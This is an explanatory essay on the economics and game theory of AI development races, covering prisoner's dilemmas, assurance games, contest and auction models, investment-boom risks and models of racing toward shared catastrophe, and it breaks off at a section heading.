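# Security arms races and the incentive to keep spending on AI

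## Why stopping can cost more than continuing

A security or capability race is repeated spending by rivals whose reward depends on how they compare with one another. Britain and Germany raced in battleships before the First World War, and AI companies now race in computing power, research staff and the release dates of new models. A farmer who makes an ordinary investment, such as draining a field, gets a better crop whatever the neighbours do. But a navy that adds a ship gains little if its rival adds one too, and it falls behind if only the rival does. Rivals can therefore spend more every year, stay level, and never reach a point where it is safe to stop.

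People now use this argument to explain why AI companies do not slow down. In July 2026, the Axios news story *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called the situation a "classic prisoner's dilemma" because everyone might be safer at a slower pace, but a laboratory or country that slows down alone risks losing commercially, technologically and strategically. Judging whether that name fits requires a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

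### The cost of stopping

A player's best reply is the choice that leaves it best off, given what its rival does. The cost of stopping is how much worse off a player would be if it stopped while its rival continued than if both continued. If a company loses money in every year of a race but would lose much more by dropping out, its cost of stopping is high, and its best reply to a rival that continues is to continue.

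Much of that loss is market or strategic position. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. It suggests that whoever makes the decisive advances first could gain influence over standards, entry to new markets, and strategic and military leverage. A player that stops leaves these advantages to its rival.

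Past investment can make stopping more costly by raising the return on further spending, although money that can't be recovered is not in itself a reason to spend more. A half-finished data centre may earn almost nothing as it stands, while the money needed to finish it may earn a good return. The same is true of a model that needs one more round of training to match its competitors. A company that stops gives up that future return. The stakes are high in AI, where Axios describes the build-out as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history.

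Stopping can also leave an organisation or a state exposed to attack. A hospital that stops updating its defences while criminals improve their tools may lose its records, and a state in the same position may lose its independence. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that a state able to survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does, whereas a state that a surprise attack could destroy has to act on the first ambiguous sign. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.

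### A two-player table

Suppose two players, A and B, each decide once whether to pause or continue, without knowing the other's decision. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Continuing is A's best choice whatever B does. It gets A 4 instead of 3 if B pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

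This arms race is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of each player's payoffs, from best to worst: continuing alone, pausing together, continuing together, and pausing alone. Neither player needs to be hostile or confused for both to continue. A promise to pause does not help, because a player that believes the other's promise does best by breaking its own.

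The game can also include a danger that falls on both players whenever at least one continues, such as an accident with a system that nobody can control. If this danger lowers each player's payoff by 2, every cell changes except the one where both pause.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A continues | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

A now does better to pause if B pauses (3 against 2), but still does better to continue if B continues (0 against −2). The game has become an assurance game, in which each player's best reply is to do what the other does. Jervis calls it the stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls it a trust dilemma. Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about risk, illustrated it in *Time* in 2023 with a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore.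 One person thinks of sprinting because Bob might sprint first, and less carefully.

A player that stops while its rival continues loses 2 in both tables (2 − 0 in the first and 0 − (−2) in the second). The shared danger removes the gain from continuing while the other side pauses, as would any danger greater than 1. The usual case for racing, "If we stop, they won't," therefore proves less than it seems to, because it assumes a rival that continues, and continuing is the best reply to that rival in both games. The games differ in what a player would do if it were sure the other had stopped. Axios' description of the lone laboratory that slows down and loses fits either table.

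A British army memorandum of 1903 that Jervis quotes has the same gap. In it, W. G. Nicholson considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up in the same position as before. Nicholson favoured building. Jervis notes that Nicholson never mentions the case in which neither country builds, and without it nobody could tell whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

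How large the danger must be to change the incentive to race depends on the size of the prize. Abraham and colleagues find the same switch in a model of two countries racing to AGI. The race stays a prisoner's dilemma only while the expected gain from speeding up exceeds the shared loss.

In an assurance game, the outcome depends on trust, and pausing may require a lot of it. Say A believes that B will pause with probability *q*. Pausing is then worth 3*q* − 2(1 − *q*) to A, and continuing is worth 2*q*, so A should pause only if *q* is above two-thirds. At even odds A continues, although both players want the same result. Continuing is therefore "risk-dominant", a term used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The greater the danger, the less trust A needs in order to pause. With a danger of 3, *q* must be above one-half, and with a danger of 4, above two-fifths.

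These calculations assume that one racer is enough to create the full danger. Pausing alone may still reduce the danger if the player that pauses might win anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states in this situation. There, if losing control would be harmful enough, a state's best response is to pause even when its rival races.

A small doubt can be enough to start an arms race that almost nobody wants. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two governments, each of which almost certainly prefers that neither arm. Neither knows the other's exact preferences, and there is a slight chance that the other will arm whatever happens. The most nervous governments arm because of that slight chance. Slightly calmer ones expect the nervous ones to arm, so they face a larger risk and arm too, which raises the risk for still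 calmer ones. If governments' preferences vary enough, the only stable outcome is a certain arms race, however rare the truly aggressive governments are. The spiral only starts if some players respond to a very small risk, and a one-in-a-hundred doubt would not move the players in the second table, who respond only to a risk of about one in three.

Baliga and Sjöström show that if aggressive governments are rare enough, exchanging non-binding messages beforehand can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. A fairly tough government mainly wants to match its rival, so it has a motive to announce that it is a hawk to reduce its uncertainty about what the rival will do. Mild and very aggressive governments both send the friendly message. Such messages don't help in a true prisoner's dilemma, where each side will continue whatever it hears. Choosing a payoff table to describe a race therefore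 also means judging whether negotiation can help.

Real rivals choose more than once, which weakens the incentive to continue even in the first table. Suppose each player pauses until the other continues, then continues in every later round. A player who breaks the pause gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so the pause holds as long as the chance of another round is at least 50%. Each side must also be able to see what the other did, which is why Jervis recommends inspection and splitting one large bargain into many small ones. The threat of retaliation weakens if one round might end the game, and Abraham and colleagues treat the arrival of AGI as such an event.

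### The security dilemma

The tables take the payoffs as given. Jervis's larger point was about why peaceful states so often face payoffs like these. He used the term "security dilemma" for the fact that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Bars on a house's windows protect the owner without threatening the neighbors. But Britain, which lived by trade, needed a navy strong enough to keep the sea lanes open, and any such navy could also raid another country's coast or cut off its colonies, whatever Britain intended.

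Governments that overlook the security dilemma tend to assume that a rival knows, as they do, that their arms are defensive. If the rival arms in response, they conclude that it must be planning an attack. Jervis also warned of the opposite mistake, which British leaders made in the 1930s when they were so alert to the dilemma that they treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances.

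According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones and on which of the two has the advantage. For spending, the second question is how much a defender must pay to offset a dollar of the other side's attacking power. If the answer is fifty cents, a dollar of new arms prompts fifty cents in reply, then twenty-five, and total spending levels off at about two dollars. If it is $1.20, each reply is larger than the last, and the exchange ends only when one side runs out of money. AI makes defensive and offensive weapons hard to tell apart, because attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws in software, but which side has the advantage has to be measured.

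### Attackers, companies and states

The term "AI race" covers several contests that have little else in common. Abraham and colleagues describe "multiple, overlapping races" with different incentives. Three of these races matter here, and stopping means something different in each.

Attackers and defenders of computer systems compete for the systems and whatever is in them. A defender usually has many rivals and often cannot identify them. If it stops, its protection stays as it is while the attackers' tools improve. A mutual pause is hardly possible, because a bank cannot sign an agreement with thieves it has never identified, or inspect them. The loss Jervis describes, from stopping while a rival continues, therefore matters more in this race than trust does.

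Companies compete for customers, revenue and the prestige of having the best model, and their main rivals are a few firms they know. Stopping can mean withholding a finished model, training a smaller one or cancelling an order for chips, and a company may be able to withstand one of these but not another. Coming second may also be tolerable, as it is in most industries. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) argues that the problem worsens as the gap between winning and losing grows, and that trust between companies eases it.

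States, in practice mostly the United States and China, compete for military and economic predominance. A government that stops has to hold back its own companies, and it will want proof that the other government is doing the same. Many people think coming second would be a disaster. A forum post of 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who warned in 2024 that a country a few months behind on AGI might stay behind for good and expected any arms-control deal to be extremely unstable. The post replies that a serious enough chance of shared catastrophe turns the contest into an assurance game. Aschenbrenner and the post disagree about the size of the payoffs in the table, which nobody has measured for states.

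The race between AI companies and the race between countries affect each other. Axios reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. But a company that cites China as its reason for not waiting for a domestic competitor is switching from one rival to another. An agreement between the two companies might remove the disadvantage of stopping in their own race without removing it in the race between the United States and China.

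### The two claims

People draw two conclusions about AI from this reasoning. One is that the race leads companies and governments to spend more on AI than they would if their rivals' spending posed no risk to them. The other is that the race makes it harder to sustain restraint, that is, to delay, limit or cancel the development or release of a system that could have gone ahead.

The fact that companies are racing to spend on AI doesn't show that stopping would cost them more than continuing. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) imagines chess champions playing fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers, which makes chess a bad strategy however hard they play. Companies may likewise be spending because falling behind would cost them more, or only because they believe it would. Either reason could sustain the spending, but better information can remove only a mistaken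 belief, not a real cost.

The claim about investment would be wrong if customer demand alone explained the spending, so that a company with the same orders and no rivals would build just as much. But demand can itself come from a race. A bank that buys AI to keep up with attackers, for example, counts as a customer in its supplier's accounts.

The claim that competition pushes developers to abandon restraint would be weakened if a developer held back a valuable system and kept holding it back after competitors released something comparable. Shelving a model few customers wanted would be weaker evidence because the developer gives up little, and a delay of a few weeks may end before any rival can profit from it. If the developer releases its system after competitors release theirs, this supports the claim only if their releases were the reason. The developer might instead have fixed the fault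 that caused the delay.

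## Economic models of how much rivals spend

In the previous section's tables, each player could only pause or continue. A company also has to decide how much to spend. Economists model that decision as a contest, in which each side pays for a better chance at a prize, whether or not it wins. The best-known version comes from Gordon Tullock's *Efficient Rent Seeking* (1980), which was about people who spend money to win favours from government. In Tullock's contest, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a company that accounts for 30% of the spending has a 30% chance of winning the prize.

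### The Tullock contest

Suppose a company spends *x*, its rivals together spend *y*, and the prize is worth *V*. The company's expected profit is *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*. One more dollar raises its chance of winning by *y*/(*x* + *y*)², so that dollar is worth *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)². The company should keep spending until the next dollar brings back exactly one dollar, which happens at

*x* = √(*Vy*) − *y*.

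Economists call this a reaction function, a rule for how one side's spending responds to the other's. With *n* identical companies, *y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*, and the rule gives *x* = *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*². Together they spend *V*(*n* − 1)/*n*, which approaches the whole value of the prize as *n* grows.

If two companies compete for a prize of $100 billion, each spends $25 billion, has an even chance of winning, and expects to net $25 billion. If both spent only $12.5 billion, the odds would still be even and each would expect to net $37.5 billion. But when one company spends $12.5 billion, the other does best by spending about $22.9 billion. It then has a 65% chance of winning and expects to net $41.8 billion, while its rival expects to net $22.9 billion. The payoffs have the same order as in a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to spend less fails for the same reason.

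Adding companies changes the result as follows, in billions of dollars.

| Companies | Each spends | All spend | Each expects to net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

A company that drops out nets nothing, so the last column also shows how much it would lose by stopping. Companies in a crowded race spend more in total than companies in a two-way race, but each loses less by leaving. Very high total spending is therefore poor evidence that any one company would lose a lot by stopping.

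A partial cut costs much less than leaving. If one of two companies halves its spending to $12.5 billion while the other stays at $25 billion, the first still wins a third of the time and nets $20.8 billion, only $4.2 billion less than before. A 10% cut would cost it about $0.13 billion. The rival would cut little in return, though, since its best reply to the halved budget is to spend $22.9 billion. If one company instead raises its spending to $50 billion, the other does best to cut back to $20.7 billion, and at $100 billion it does best to spend nothing, so the model has no runaway spiral like the one in which each dollar of arms prompts $1.20 in reply.

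The model goes wrong when a company has no rivals left. With *y* at zero, a single dollar wins the whole prize, so a leader whose competitors had all quit would stop spending too. An AI company seems unlikely to do that, because customers pay for what an AI system can do as well as for its rank, and a better system can bring in work that no earlier one could handle.

A small change to the example allows for this. Let the industry's revenue, in billions, be 20 times the square root of its total spending, and let companies divide it in proportion to what each spends. A company on its own would spend $100 billion, take in $200 billion and keep $100 billion. Two rivals would spend $112.5 billion each and together take in $300 billion and keep only $75 billion. The race more than doubles total spending, but if one company left, the other would cut its spending only from $112.5 billion to $100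 billion. The race can therefore have raised total spending even if a leader goes on spending nearly as much without a close rival.

The other reason for a leader to keep spending is that new rivals can enter. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery explained the incentive in *Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982). Suppose a monopolist earns $100 billion, but it would earn only $40 billion if it shared the market with an entrant, which would also earn $40 billion. The entrant would pay up to $40 billion to get in, while the monopolist would pay up to $60 billion to keep it out. Jennifer Reinganum found in 1983 that the entrant can have the stronger incentive when nobody knows who will make a discovery or when. A new product that replaces the monopolist's own is worth less to the monopolist than to an entrant with nothing to replace.

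*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) finds a similar defensive motive among hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centres. A hyperscaler that does not invest may lose business customers and partnerships with model developers. Under the paper's test, the investment pays if yearly AI revenue covers the equipment's cost divided by its useful life, plus running costs and the cost of capital. For $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years, with $15 billion in yearly running costs and a 10% cost of capital, the required revenue is $45 billion a year. If the equipment lasts only three years, the requirement rises to about $58 billion. A company that expected only $40 billion a year over five years might still build if it would otherwise lose more than $5 billion a year on its existing business. Building would then be its best response to its rivals' investment, but its shareholders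 would be worse off than if no company had built.

### Auctions in which the losers pay

In Tullock's contest, a company that spends slightly less than its rival still wins almost half the time. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder always wins and everyone pays what they bid. No fixed pair of bids is stable. If one company bids $60 billion for the $100 billion prize, the other will bid a little more, and they will keep outbidding each other until the bids reach $100 billion and one of them would rather bid nothing. But if it bids nothing, the other could win with a tiny bid.

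In equilibrium, each company picks its bid at random, with every amount between zero and $100 billion equally likely. A bid of $70 billion then wins the $100 billion prize 70% of the time, so it brings in $70 billion on average and makes no profit. The same holds for any other bid. The two companies spend an average of $50 billion each, which together equals the full value of the prize, and half the time they spend more than that. Either company could stay out and be no worse off on average.

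Martin Shubik's dollar auction, published in 1971, shows how rivals can end up spending more than a prize is worth, one small step at a time. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Suppose the bids stand at 90 and 95 cents. The lower bidder can quit and lose 90 cents, or bid a dollar and break even if that bid wins. The other bidder then faces a loss of 95 cents and can reduce it to five cents by winning at $1.05. Both are soon bidding more than a dollar, although each bid looked sensible when it was made.

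In a dollar auction, both bidders pay their final bids, but only the higher bidder wins the dollar. A bid of 90 cents counts towards the next bid, so adding ten cents can win a whole dollar. This is the only reason the 90 cents matters, although people often describe continuing to bid as throwing good money after bad. A half-finished data centre raises the return on further spending in the same way. Barry O'Neill showed in 1986 that if both bidders have limited budgets and know them, the right opening bid can prevent escalation by making it pointless for the other bidder to reply. Companies that can raise more money from investors during the race have no such fixed limit.

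In a war of attrition, rivals pay to stay in and the last one left takes the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to explain how long animals keep up a contest over food or territory. Suppose that staying in costs each of two companies $10 billion a year and the prize is again $100 billion. In the symmetric equilibrium, each company has about a 10% chance of quitting in any given year. Waiting another year costs its rival $10 billion and brings a 10% chance of winning $100 billion, so the rival is indifferent between waiting and leaving. The race lasts five years on average, and the companies' combined spending averages $100 billion, the full value of the prize.

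After three years, each company has spent $30 billion and faces the same choice it faced on the first day. It stays because its rival may be about to quit, which is as likely as it was at the start, and not because of the money it has already spent. The game also has equilibria in which one company is sure that its rival will never quit and so leaves at once. Each company therefore has a motive to look as if it will never quit, for instance by announcing construction contracts that would be expensive to cancel.

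### Patent races and preemption

Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) modelled companies racing for a discovery that only the first to make it can exploit. Each company chooses its research spending at the start. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely, but the date still depends on chance. As more companies join, each spends less, as in Tullock's contest, but the discovery tends to come sooner. If the winner's reward equals the discovery's value to society, the companies together spend more than is best for society, because each ignores how its own spending reduces the others' chances of winning.

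No company in Loury's model can pull ahead, since a decade of failed research leaves it no closer to success than a newcomer. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole instead let experience improve a company's chances. If companies can watch each other's progress closely, even a small head start can end the race. The follower knows that the leader will match any extra effort and stay ahead, so it stops spending. The race continues if the follower has some way to leapfrog the leader, for example because the leader learns of the follower's effort only after a delay.

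Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar result in 1985 for a race with a fixed number of steps. Suppose each step costs $30 billion, the prize is $100 billion, the leader needs one more step and the follower needs three. With no rival, the follower would spend the $90 billion it needs to finish. But the leader can finish for $30 billion as soon as the follower moves, so the follower gives up at the outset. In 1987, Harris and Vickers added chance to the steps and found that the leader tried harder than the follower, and that both tried hardest when they were close together.

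These results suggest that not every company has to keep up with its rivals' spending. A company far enough behind should stop racing, and one far enough ahead can slow down with little risk. Slowing down hurts a company most when the race is close. But the results depend on the race having a finishing line, and the market for AI models doesn't obviously have one. A company that loses one year can buy newer chips and compete for customers the next.

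*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models this kind of repeated race. Each month, two developers decide whether to pay a fixed cost to release a version at the frontier, the best that current technology allows, or to let their existing version age. The paper's estimates of how customers choose give a developer level with its rivals 27% of the market. Its share rises to 46% if it moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability and drops to 14% if it falls behind by the same amount. The average of 46 and 14 is 30, which is more than 27, so a developer whose rivals keep pace with one another does better to jump ahead or fall back than to stay level. The paper calls this a preemption game, in which the reward goes to whoever moves first.

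This matters for restraint because a developer can lose its advantage just by releasing a finished model late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies release systems whose deployment carries a safety risk. It finds that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to deploy earlier than would maximise their joint profit, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. But competition can also cause delay. If one company's release reveals how safe the technology is, its rivals may prefer to wait and learn from it at no cost to themselves, unless being first is worth more to them.

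### The Bank for International Settlements model

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, applied contest theory to the current AI boom in *The AI investment race* (July 2026). In the model, companies compete over time for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. As in Tullock's contest, part of what each company gains comes out of its rivals' share, so together they invest more than the technology's return to society justifies.

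Companies in the model also have a reason to commit early, because whoever invests first gets a head start. They must therefore choose how much to build before they know how much revenue the technology will bring. Shortages can add to the pressure to commit early. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* notes that electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment are scarce, and that companies trying to secure future capacity sign long contracts that leave them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

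Companies in the model pay for part of this spending with debt and part through circular financing. In a typical circular deal, a chip maker or hyperscaler buys a stake in an AI laboratory, which commits to buying chips or computing power from that shareholder for several years. If revenue falls short, companies that can't pay their debts have to sell equipment, but AI hardware is specialised, and the most likely buyers are other AI companies with the same problem. Prices collapse in a fire sale, and the losses grow with the amount of debt. Circular financing can spread the damage, because when a laboratory fails, its shareholder loses both its investment and its future sales to the laboratory. In the paper's network analysis, the failure of one company can cause others to fail, especially where a few companies hold most of the links.

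Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's values using company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline case, which the paper calls conservative, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. They invest about three times that amount when demand is less elastic, meaning that lower prices attract fewer extra sales. In the model, larger booms end in deeper busts, the rush to commit early makes a bust more likely, and only a strong productivity gain from AI can sustain the boom.

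When extra capacity brings in little extra revenue, the industry is close to Tullock's contest for a fixed prize, and a company that builds gains mostly by taking revenue from its competitors. In the earlier two-company example with growing revenue, total spending was 2.25 times what a single company would choose. If revenue grew with the fifth root of spending instead of the square root, it would be almost 4 times.

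The annual report, published a few weeks before the paper, used the same model to examine when the sector as a whole would lose money. Its measure, net economic surplus, is revenue minus debt service and capital expenditure (capex), the spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The report considers total AI capex of roughly $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030. In the "AI delivers" scenario, the sector earns all the expected revenue. In "AI disappoints", productivity is 50% lower, some of the partnerships between hyperscalers and laboratories dissolve, and companies sell assets to pay their debts. The surplus shrinks as competition drives capex up, and according to the report, it could become negative in adverse scenarios.

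The model assumes that AI companies are in this kind of contest and shows what would follow. Rungcharoenkitkul chose values that fit the companies' accounts and deals, but that fit does not test the assumption, because a company that faced no rivals and expected enormous demand might borrow and build on the same scale. The annual report says only that the race "may be partly driven" by a perception that only a few companies will dominate. Changing one assumption about demand moves the estimate from 1.5 to three, so neither number should be read as a measurement of waste.

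The report also compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias, the electrification boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom, all of which ended in recession. These precedents are a reason to take the risk of a bust seriously, but they don't show how likely one is, because the comparison leaves out investment booms that paid off.

Writers also disagree about whether a few companies will take most of the revenue. The essay *Up the Stack* describes today's models as largely undifferentiated and easy to switch between, and predicts that competition will push the price of running them towards cost. If that is right, the prize may be much smaller than the companies think. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, think it more likely that switching costs for AI applications will stay high enough to keep today's leading groups dominant even when better products appear.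 The prize would then still be large, but it would go to the companies that hold the customers, which may not be those with the best models.

*Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026) examines how revenue could also disappoint because the workers AI displaces are consumers. If automation moves enough income from wages into further AI investment, the market for what that investment produces shrinks. Rivals would then be competing for a prize that gets smaller as they spend, which would be worse for them than any of the examples above.

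### What counts as too much

Over-investment means spending above the level that would maximise the joint or social return, and those two levels can be far apart. *The AI investment race* compares spending with the socially efficient level. The annual report's surplus is a narrower measure because it counts only what companies take in and pay out. If a hospital would have paid $10 million for an AI service that costs it $1 million, that surplus excludes the other $9 million. The sector could therefore lose money while the public gained, as happened with some of the railways.

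In the example of the two companies with growing revenue, the companies together spend $225 billion, although $100 billion would maximise their joint profit. If every dollar of revenue comes with 50 cents of benefit to people outside the two companies, the socially efficient amount is $225 billion, exactly what the companies spend. If the outside benefit is a dollar, the efficient amount is $400 billion, so the companies spend too little even though they are racing.

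Many economists think outside benefits of this size are normal in research. Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that private companies do too little research because others can use a discovery without paying its full value. But one company's research can also harm its competitors. *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen, compared the two effects using data on American companies from 1981 to 2001. It measured separately how close companies were in technology and in the products they sold. Research by companies with similar technology helped a company, while research by its product-market rivals hurt it. The help was larger, and the paper estimated that the social return to research was at least twice the private return.

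Theory alone can't settle which effect is larger. In Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's 1992 model of growth through creative destruction, each innovator builds on earlier discoveries and destroys the previous leader's profits, and the economy can end up with too much research or too little. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) applies such a model to AI and emphasizes the destroyed profits, which companies ignore when deciding how much to invest. According to the commentary, cheap competitors such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek make a lead less valuable by shortening the time a company can profit from it, but they may also force companies to race harder to stay at the frontier.

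The average from Bloom and colleagues may not apply to AI, because so much of the money goes into hardware. Competitors can often learn and use a laboratory's better training method, but they can't copy its data centre. Customers may still benefit from the extra capacity if it makes AI cheaper, but only for as long as the equipment lasts. After the telecom bust of 2001, new companies could buy long-lived networks at very low prices. Kshirsagar and Chen argue that AI chips wear out or become obsolete too quickly for that to happen again. The argument that companies over-invest is therefore stronger for chips than for research, where the race may partly make up for companies otherwise having too little reason to pursue discoveries.

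## Models of races that could end in a shared disaster

In the contests described so far, the worst outcome is that the competitors waste their money. Other models add the chance that going too fast causes a disaster that harms every competitor. The earlier payoff tables used a fixed level of danger, but in most of these models the danger depends on how fast or how carelessly the rivals move. The models can therefore be used to examine whether the danger would make the rivals slow down.

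### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some upper limit, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working safely and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, so at an enmity of 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

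With an enmity of 1 and an upper limit of 2 on capability, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster.

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins. When five teams know nothing about their capabilities, each wins a fifth of the time, so a team has less to lose by cutting safety than it would in a race between two. Knowing about capabilities also adds danger, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Reducing enmity to 0.5 makes the race much safer, lowering the 60% in the table to 20%.

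Adding teams can reduce the danger if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams gamble and they seldom win against many rivals. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also found that a race is usually safer when states know one another's capabilities than when each knows only its own. States compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically when they discover that they are close.

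In Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the number of firms exceeds a threshold, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI more or less dangerous, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below that threshold.

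*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can wait to use a technology until they understand it better. A state that is far behind tends to give up, but one that is only a little behind a hated rival may gamble on an unsafe version. Making the technology safer can also raise the total risk, because states become more willing to use it. In one example, while one state is ahead, neither uses the most powerful version it can build if each attempt has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, both always use it.

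### Two firms that can change speed

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once, but real developers can speed up or slow down at any time and react when a competitor does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that do this. At every moment, each firm picks a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.

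There is no risk as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing doesn't remove this risk immediately, because the existing system stays dangerous until safety catches up. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Because development is free in the model, it describes how fast firms advance but not how much they spend.

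Suppose firms discount future profits at 10% a year (*r* = 0.10), racing together raises each firm's profit by 5% a year (α − β = 0.05), and safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5). The firms start level, exactly at the threshold. If they pace, which here means advancing only as fast as safety does, their profits grow by 2.5% a year without risk. Each firm is then worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/0.075 = 13.3

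times its current yearly profit. If they race, profits grow twice as fast, but the firms face a hazard λ, the yearly rate at which disaster strikes. Suppose that it stays constant however far they go beyond the threshold. Each firm is then worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

That is 16.7 at a hazard of 1% and 10 at a hazard of 5%. Racing and pacing are worth the same at 2.5%.

This calculation compares the two firms' joint payoffs, so it shows which course they would choose together. It does not establish an equilibrium, because each firm decides alone and may gain by departing from that course.

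If one of two pacing firms breaks away and races, it alone determines how far the frontier is above safety, so it runs the same risk as in a joint race. It also earns at least as much as in a joint race, because its rival can't be any further along. Either firm can therefore secure at least the value of a joint race whatever the other does, and pacing collapses if that value is above 13.3. If the value is lower, pacing can last, because a firm that falls behind races until it catches up, so the one that broke away never gets a real lead. The lowest hazard at which pacing can last is therefore also 2.5%.

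The calculation is different for two racing firms. Suppose α is 0.08, β is 0.03, and one firm is slightly ahead and at the safety threshold. If it slows to the speed of safety for a while, it gives up 4 percentage points of its own profit growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. Its rival's progress costs it 3% a year either way. Slowing down therefore pays only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 4% in this example.

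These two limits produce three regions.

| Yearly hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 2.5% | Only racing |
| 2.5% to 4% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 4% | Only pacing |

At a hazard of 3%, each firm is worth 13.3 if both pace and 12.5 if both race, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. This is the assurance game again, played over time. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a leader slows down, lets its rival catch up, and then has to resume racing because the rival never slowed. The leader earns only about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout, but that loss is enough to deter it from slowing down.

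The model contains no prisoner's dilemma between pacing and racing, as long as each firm sees the other's progress immediately. When two firms start level at the threshold, they can keep pacing at any hazard where it is better for both. Below a hazard of 2.5%, they race because racing is better for both. Racing may still be much worse for everyone else, since the firms count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. If they also counted the harm to the public, they would pace at lower hazards.

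Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because it reduces the extra growth that racing brings over pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the limits fall from 2.5% and 4% to 1% and 1.6%, and at a hazard of 3% racing is no longer an equilibrium. But if the hazard starts at zero and builds up as the firms move further beyond the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close *g* is to 1. Firms that are already far above the threshold may also race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean years of lost growth while the danger continued.

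### When rivals cannot see internal capabilities

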